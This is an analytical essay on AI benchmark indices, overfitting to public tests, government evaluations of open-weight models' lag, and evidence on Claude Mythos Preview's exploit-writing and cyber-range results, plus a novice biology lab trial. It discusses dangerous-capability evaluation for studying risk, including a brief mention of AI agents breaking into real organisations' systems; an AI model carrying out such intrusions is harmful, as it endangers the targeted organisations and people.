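Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested an earlier version of the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. They compared the resulting ability estimates with METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models to work out the relationship and the rest to check it. They measured fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse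 ones. The combined index scored 0.85. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench (a broad test of reasoning and other skills) had negative values.

This is good evidence that many public scores together are more informative than one, but weaker evidence that the index measures general ability. The models span several years, and two measures that both rise over time will correlate even if they have little else in common. METR's tasks also lean towards software work, one of the main things developers train models to do.

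### What the common factor explains

Epoch AI compared models' rankings across the benchmarks in its database. It found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. It warns that a wide range of model release dates inflates such correlations, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

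Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, as one would expect if it measured general ability.

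The second component was only borderline significant, but it was interpretable. Its weights were positive for tests of computer use and office work, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which Claude models did better than expected from their overall ability on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

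These differences match what outsiders believe about the companies' priorities, and they are relevant to why the first component is so large. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

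The argument that distortions cancel out has a serious problem if developers train towards all the popular benchmarks together, because the distortions then all point the same way. A common factor can then reflect shared training targets as well as shared ability. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are widely used and economically valuable, which are also the ones developers have most reason to train for, and it acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models as a result. *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes what the index measures as a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks".

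The formula cannot correct for this because it gives each question the same difficulty for every model. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 solves 27% of benchmark questions with a difficulty of 2. Reinforcement learning on similar questions then raises its score to 50% without helping it elsewhere. If the developer has done this for every benchmark in the pool, the program will estimate the model's ability as 2 and predict a score of 27% on a hacking test with a difficulty of 3, where the model's real chance of success is still 12%.

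If the pool also contains tests the developer could not train for, the model's scores on those will fall below the prediction. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it follows the common factor. Outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on, but they can use private tests as a partial substitute.

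### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released the month before. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, were not public. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI also built, has 285 difficult "capture the flag" exercises, a standard form of hacking practice.

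| Benchmark | Domain | Access | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
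| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | Not given | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall ability | All | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated overall ability with the one-parameter model, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models and giving each domain equal weight. Each 400-point increase on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

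On this measure, DeepSeek V4 performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

### Overfitting and its rivals

If DeepSeek V4 had overfitted to public benchmarks, it would be expected to match Opus 4.6 on those and fall behind on the private ones. The results roughly fit this pattern. DeepSeek V4 ranged from 5 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 1 point behind it on the five science and mathematics tests, and was 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified. It was 16 points behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2.

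CTF-Archive is an exception because it is public, yet DeepSeek V4 was 14 points behind on it, by CAISI's estimate from a subset of the tasks. Overfitting could still explain this result, since developers seldom report scores on CTF-Archive and so have little reason to train for it. But DeepSeek V4 may just be better at mathematics and science than at hacking and abstract puzzles, which is a simpler explanation and fits the result just as well. CAISI gave cyber and abstract reasoning two fifths of the total weight, while DeepSeek's report included neither CTF-Archive nor ARC-AGI-2. A different mix of domains could lengthen the lag even if no score were inflated. CAISI could show how much this matters by publishing the lag with each domain left out in turn.

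The two software tests allow a comparison within one domain. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the private one, PortBench. This wider private gap is not strong evidence that DeepSeek V4 overfitted, because GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, by almost the same margins, 8 and 37 points. Either GPT-5.4 mini had overfitted to a similar degree, or PortBench has a steeper slope, meaning that it separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply. CAISI's one-parameter model has no slope parameter, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

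Easy tests could also explain much of DeepSeek's more favorable comparison. GPT-5.4 mini scored within 10 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of CAISI's science and mathematics tests, although their overall ability estimates were 511 points apart. Tests on which every strong model scores above 90% will make an eight-month lag look small, even if no model was trained specifically for them.

Differences in test settings are a less convincing explanation. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA. That result is weak evidence about agent tasks, for which CAISI used a standard harness and capped the tokens a model could use. The cap was lower for SWE-bench Verified than for PortBench, and CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' for reasons like these. If DeepSeek trained its model in a different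 harness, the standard one might lower that model's scores more than its rivals'. But the largest gap was on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI does not list among the agent tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 has a different weakness as a neutral standard. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, suspects that training on the public puzzles raises scores on the hidden ones. If American companies trained their models on the public puzzles more than DeepSeek did, some of the 17-point gap reflects overfitting by the higher-scoring American models.

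CAISI's position as a government evaluator is also a reason for caution. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek responded to President Trump's instruction to study Chinese models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's tasks to see whether they favour particular models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the tests DeepSeek V4 failed, but the 2025 evaluation had already found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber, so CAISI could have guessed where a new DeepSeek model would do badly. CAISI also reported results in DeepSeek V4's favour, such as a lower cost than GPT-5.4 mini's on five of seven benchmarks.

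Overfitting probably accounts for some of the six-month difference, but CAISI's results don't show how much. The choice of domains and the number of easy tests could explain a large part of the difference. The evaluation also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since it compares finished models from different companies. Better evidence would come from giving each model public and private tests of the same kind and difficulty, both before and after RL.

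### More models, public and private

Other comparisons of open and closed models, which don't rely on a government, find a similar difference between public and private tests. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models*, by people who run the WeirdML benchmark, used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, it counted the months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

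This supports the overfitting explanation, but other differences between the public and private benchmarks could exaggerate the gap on the private ones. All three benchmarks in the analysis's "reasoning" category are private, and that category has the largest gap. Some evaluators also protect their questions by running open models through outside companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower scores. Some closed developers may have seen parts of the "private" tests. For instance, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI sets are only semi-private.

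The gap followed a similar trend on both kinds of benchmark. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and then widened. Public scores may therefore show correctly whether the gap is growing, even if they understate its size by nearly half.

Epoch AI used its index to estimate that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. It notes that the true lag may be longer because open-weight developers plausibly optimise harder for public benchmarks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, but he calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

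### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

CAISI's next assessment shows how sensitive an overall lag is to the choice of tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

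GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified but only 41.7% on PortBench, CAISI's private test, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The PortBench result does not support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight tests in the July table that both had taken. If they were equally able, GLM-5.2 should have had the longer lag, since it came out nearly two months later, but its lag was two months shorter. Its better score on the eighth test, CTF-Archive (39.3% to 32%), may partly explain this. CAISI had also changed the set of tests, which could account for some of the apparent narrowing. The July version added ExploitBench, a hacking test, and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most.

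The July results also suggest that disagreement between public and private tests is not limited to Chinese or open models. Opus 4.8 scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench. It also scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 had in May on the public test but less than 1 point higher on the private one, which is consistent with benchmark-specific improvement. But the standard error of Opus 4.8's PortBench score alone is 4 points, so a true gain of 8 points on both tests remains possible. Repairing faults and porting tools are also different skills, and Anthropic may have improved only one of them.

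Small changes in set-up also affected some results. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and reports that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The prompt asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence, but taught no mathematics. A difference of that size is enough to change the ranking on tests where the leading models are only a few points apart.

The gap between American and Chinese models can look small or large depending on the benchmark. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that top Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%. The figure came from LiveBench, one of the two benchmarks that Ho and colleagues had found worse than useless for predicting time horizons. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on it, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. In late November,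 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited another combined index, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Newer models accounted for some of the difference, but the index had also recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

### The lag on cyber tasks

For dangerous capabilities, a regulator may learn more from private tests in the relevant field than from an overall score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate from such tests in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

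AISI ran two kinds of test:

- Narrow tasks, 70 in all, each test a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a web application. With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier, including Opus 4.6, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
- Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model about seven months older.

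AISI and CAISI used different tasks and both found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking skills, so the result is less likely to be due to one evaluator's choices. The longer lag on the ranges is less certain, because AISI has fewer of them. A model that stalls on a range may lack hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan, and the results don't show which. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

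Later tests give conflicting results on how open models compare. In joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. CAISI gave its estimate a large margin of error because it used only ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks.

An Israeli company, A Security, got the opposite result in November using web applications it had built for the test, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested. If open models were good only at tests they had trained on, they should have done badly here. But each application had only 14 flaws, so the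 margin over the best closed model, which found 86%, was one flaw. The models also worked inside A Security's own attack system, and the comparison included none of Anthropic's models.

AISI warns that its estimate applies only to cyber and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". A regulator therefore cannot use the lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking to estimate the lag in biology. A general index cannot easily fill such gaps, because it reflects only the subjects its benchmarks cover. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the main index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to produce a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch then scales each domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general ability, but not whether hacking ability has grown faster than general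 ability over the years.

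## Whether gains on useful work carry over to dangerous capabilities

The lag between two models on hacking tests does not reveal whether training for useful work makes a model better at hacking, because the training tasks of the closed models are secret. The usual reason to expect carry-over is an argument with four steps:

1. Harmful work needs many of the same component skills as useful work.
2. Reinforcement learning on useful work improves those components.
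3. No other component is missing that would stop the harmful work from succeeding.
4. The proxy task measures all of the harmful work.

If all four are true, a model that improves on useful tasks also becomes more capable of dangerous ones, and evaluators will see the increase on their proxies. A bad proxy hides or exaggerates that increase but does not make the model any safer.

Missing components matter because a harmful project usually fails if any stage of it fails. Suppose a break-in has four stages, and the model's chances at them are independent:

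P(break-in) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of three steps in a break-in: finding a flaw, moving through the network and copying the data. It succeeds only 5% of the time at a fourth, writing the program that exploits the flaw. Its chance of a complete break-in is 0.9³ × 0.05, or 3.6%. Training that raises the three strong skills to 99% increases this to only 4.9%, while training that raises the weak skill to 50% increases it to 36%. Scores on a coding benchmark that mostly tests the strong skills would rise in the first case and stay flat in the second.

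### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Suppose a program reserves memory for a 100-character name but never checks the length, so a longer name overwrites the memory next to it. To fix this, a programmer has to read the code, reproduce the crash and trace its cause. An attacker has to do much the same, then choose the extra characters so that the computer treats them as instructions. Security researchers call the flaw a vulnerability and the working attack an exploit.

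Useful and dangerous work require many of the same skills, but the additional skills needed for dangerous work can be a real obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026, was good at finding vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners, largely because of the model's hacking skills. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the Firefox experiment with the new model and got 181 working exploits.

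Other tests also show a jump, but its size depends on how each test defines success. The CyberGym scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks released after the model.

| Test | What the model has to do with a known vulnerability | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
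|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crash the program | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym | Run unauthorised code, with optional defences off | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Run any code it likes in a browser's JavaScript engine, with defences on | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

The 16-point rise on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, gave little indication that the model could now do something its predecessor almost never managed. CyberGym tests whether a model can make a program crash, which is the part of an attacker's work that programmers also do.

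The one-parameter model from item response theory can help check whether the rises really differ. It implies that a more able AI model's odds of success are higher by the same multiple on every test. Mythos Preview's odds were about 2.4 times those of Opus 4.6 on CyberGym and about 12 times on ExploitGym. One explanation is that exploit development improved more than other skills. Another is that faulty tasks in CyberGym left little room for higher scores. If the highest achievable score were 85% instead of 100%, the multiple on CyberGym would be about 11, close to that on ExploitGym.

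Anthropic ran its own models on both new benchmarks, so the results are not fully independent, though the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts. ExploitBench also describes a case that memorization is unlikely to explain. The public exploits for one old vulnerability worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. It used a plan that a member of the ExploitBench team had once discussed in private and dismissed as too complicated.

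### From hacking puzzles to a whole attack

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of them, ten times each, and it solved the challenge every time. A perfect score only sets a lower limit on ability, and Anthropic considers the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

A second problem is that models may remember the solutions to such tests. Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that nobody has reported yet. Mythos Preview found, among others, a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

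A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published, so zero-days avoid contamination better than any benchmark can. However, they do not rule out training on the test task. A model trained on ten thousand old vulnerabilities might well find new ones, just as a model trained on GSM8K's training questions can answer its test questions.

The UK's AISI has tried to test models on something closer to a whole attack. Its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step cyber range where it also tested open-weight models. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords and move between machines, using a standard set of hacking tools.

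AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In a later round, it finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

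A long chain makes small improvements in the components look dramatic. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step and stops at its first failure, it finishes the attack with probability p³². A completion rate of 30% corresponds to a p of 96.3%, and a rate of 60% to 98.4%. Doubling the number of successful attacks therefore takes an improvement of only 2 points per step, which is too small for most benchmarks to detect. (With ten attempts in each round, the rise from 3 to 6 could also be chance.)

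The same formula also gives a rough test for a missing component. If every step is equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about 22% of its attempts, and the chance of it finishing none of ten is about 9%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, but this is only a hint that particular steps were stopping it.

The simulation is easier than a real attack in some ways, because the model starts with network access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. But the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with a larger token budget might get further.

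A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview initially failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems between the attacker and the machinery, so the failure was no evidence about its ability to sabotage machinery. The model later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

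### How unusual the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. It found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some of the disagreement about the model came from a mix-up between versions. Early evaluations used an internal checkpoint that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, whereas partners received a much stronger version in April. The change in version probably also explains the difference between AISI's two rounds. Other early comparisons used benchmarks on which both companies' models already scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would hardly have shown.

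The index mostly measures exploit development. Epoch AI had no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so it used indirect evidence. It counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in model usage to find vulnerabilities, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had funded the search.

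Results on curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, suggest as much. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. However, partners reported that the model raised few false alarms overall. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which lets it check that a flaw is real.

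The clearest improvement was in exploit development, the part of hacking that ordinary programming uses least. This is only weak evidence that the skill came from more than better coding. Better coding alone might have helped most with finding flaws, which is close to code review, but earlier models were already good at that and had less room to improve.

### Did Anthropic train the model to hack?

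Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities. If they are right, this is the most important known case of gains on useful work carrying over to a dangerous capability.

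A competing view is that the hacking skill came mainly from RL on hacking tasks. Its supporters have no inside information, but their argument is reasonable. Hacking is almost ideal for training with verifiable rewards, because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of free software to attack. Anthropic already had the tools for training coding agents, and it could have turned the hacking tests it used for safety checks into training environments with little extra work. The model's gains also fit this view, since they appear to be largest in hacking, smaller in coding and smaller again in most other fields.

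The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because "explicitly" does not rule out training on closely related skills. Anthropic said in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that it had invested in improving Claude's ability to find, analyse and repair vulnerabilities. As a result, its mid-sized model Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1, which was two months older and had been Anthropic's best, at discovering vulnerabilities and other cyber skills. That work concerned an earlier model and does not show what went into Mythos Preview. If Anthropic continued it, though, Mythos Preview could have been trained on thousands of exercises in defensive security and none in attack. Anthropic's sentence would then be true, but the skill would have carried over only between closely related tasks.

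The *System Card* offers some evidence of a general improvement but does not settle the matter. It says that Mythos Preview was trained on a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data, and then underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", but it does not list the RL tasks. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which is based mostly on internal benchmarks. On that index, progress in the period leading up to Mythos Preview was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the timeline. Anthropic attributes the faster progress to human research advances, which it has described to outside reviewers but not to the public. It also warns that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely and that a different selection could change the result.

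Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, drew the opposite conclusion. *Claude Mythos #3* quotes him as saying that the model was not even better at biology than the last one and was "tuned to particular things". Anthropic considers the model more capable than its predecessors in biology and chemistry, but says the difference hardly changes its assessment of the risk of weapons. One would expect uneven gains from targeted training, but also from a general improvement that supplied the last missing skill in one field and not in another.

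### Why scores can't settle the dispute

Public scores hardly help here, because both explanations predict most of them.

| Observation | If general improvement produced the skill | If practice at hacking produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks on Cybench | Expected | Expected |
| New vulnerabilities found | Expected | Expected |
| Gains across several kinds of hacking | Expected | Expected if the practice was varied |
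| Larger gains in hacking than elsewhere | Possible if exploit development had been the missing skill | Expected |
| Faster progress on a broad index | Expected | Possible if other training improved too |

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should move an observer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | practice) / P(evidence | general improvement)

Full marks on Cybench are about equally likely whether or not the model had practised, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The unusually large gains in hacking are perhaps twice as likely if it had practised, so an observer who began at even odds would then be only 67% confident that it had. A harder public benchmark would measure the skill better but would have the same problem. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations' systems, which shows that the skill works outside simulations,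 but a break-in looks the same however the model learned to do it.

Disclosure of the training tasks could also decide the question. Anthropic could publish, or show to an auditor, how many of its RL tasks involved finding, repairing or exploiting vulnerabilities, and what the graders rewarded. Epoch AI's account distinguishes an early checkpoint from the stronger April version, so even a list of the tasks used between those two would be informative.

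The other is a comparison with the relevant tasks removed. A developer would train a second copy of the same starting model, replacing every security task with the same amount of other work, and give both copies the same hacking tests. The contribution of the security tasks would then be

share of gain = (score with them − score without them) / (score with them − score before RL)

Suppose a model completes 2% of a set of attacks before training, 40% after full training, and 30% after the same training without security tasks. The security tasks would account for 10 of the 38 percentage points gained, or 26%, so most of the gain would have carried over from other work. If the model trained without security tasks had completed only 5% of the attacks, those tasks would account for 35 of the 38 points, or 92%.

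This experiment would be expensive at the scale of a leading model, and it would require deciding what counts as a security task. Many ordinary bugs are also vulnerabilities, so a strict filter would remove some of the coding practice whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. Running it with both a strict and a loose filter would show how much the choice matters. Both copies would still have learned something about hacking from articles and published code during pretraining, so the comparison would show only what RL on security tasks added and wouldn't fully explain where the skill came from.

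How useful public coding scores are as a warning depends on whether hacking skill follows from coding skill or requires separate practice. If it follows from coding skill, developers who improve their models' coding will also improve their hacking, whether they want to or not, and a rise in coding scores is a reason to test for hacking. If it requires practice, a developer could limit it by leaving that practice out of training. But another developer could add the practice to a model with unremarkable coding scores, and nobody would notice from those scores. In either case, other companies will probably catch up. In May, Cheng and colleagues thought that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

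### From written biology to the laboratory

The carry-over argument is much weaker for biological weapons. Useful and harmful biology do share components, since making a vaccine and making a weapon may both require growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA. RL can plausibly improve a model's written answers about such work, because a program can grade answers to questions with known solutions. But a person has to carry out the instructions, and a novice may not be able to, however good the instructions are.

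Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI models blocked.

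Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received an objective for each task but no procedure, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The companies' safety filters were off, so the filters could not have caused unhelpful answers.

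The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to a quarter or more than doubled it. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant benefit, so the trial could detect only a very large effect on the whole sequence.

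Several other results point towards a modest benefit:

- In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant.
- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
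- An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers chose the pooled analysis after learning that few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. Its range also includes no effect. Still, it gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped, and a result of "no significant difference" is not evidence that the models were useless.

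The benefit was modest even though leading models at the time were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for the trial based on their scores on relevant benchmarks, but those scores did not mean that a novice with a chatbot would perform anything like an expert.

The trial's records suggest which components were missing. The models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To help with assembling DNA, the models also had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular fragments and chemicals, which they often got wrong. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

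A shortage of feedback probably made the errors worse. Carlini and colleagues confirmed memory errors with an automatic tool that had not yet given them a false alarm. A novice who follows a wrong instruction in the laboratory, by contrast, may learn days later that the cells have died, without learning why. Quick and reliable checks help RL as well as hackers, so training on useful work will probably carry over to hacking sooner than to laboratory work.

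Newer models could do considerably better than those in the trial, which date from mid-2025. Better sequence analysis alone might remove one of the obstacles, and users are likely to become better at getting what they need from a model. Those improvements would also raise scores on written benchmarks. But the trial cannot show how much laboratory success would rise with a given rise in written scores, because it tested models from only one period and did not compare versions from before and after RL.

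The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists. A scientist with the practical skills may lack only a piece of specialist knowledge, and a model that supplies it could turn failure into success. In the formula for the break-in, the expert and the novice have different weak stages, so the same improvement in a model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all. The trial is itself a proxy, because its task, producing a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory, leaves out obtaining dangerous material, avoiding detection and using the result as a weapon.

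### General and dangerous scores that rise together

If general and dangerous scores had always risen together, a regulator might not need to understand the components. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined a related pattern by comparing dozens of chat models' scores on benchmarks presented as measures of safety with the models' general capability and training compute. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both, and the paper argues that developers could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

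For dangerous capabilities, a strong correlation would be more useful, because it would let a regulator estimate the danger from scores that are already public. But even a strong correlation leaves a lot of error. If general and dangerous scores have a correlation of r, predictions of the dangerous score have a typical error of

√(1 − r²) × (standard deviation of dangerous scores)

With a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is about 9 points. The error would be larger for a model that is exceptional at hacking, which is the model a regulator most needs to know about.

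A wide range of release dates inflates the correlation between models' general and hacking scores. The correlation also does not show how a round of training changes any one model. Suppose training one model on office work raises its general score by 10 points but does not change its hacking score. One model among dozens would hardly affect the correlation, but anyone who used the correlation to predict this model's hacking score would wrongly predict a rise.

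Trends over time have the same weakness, although the ones for software and hacking are very similar. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security, citing METR, gives a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering over the same period. At those rates, task length grows roughly sixfold per year in hacking and sevenfold in software.

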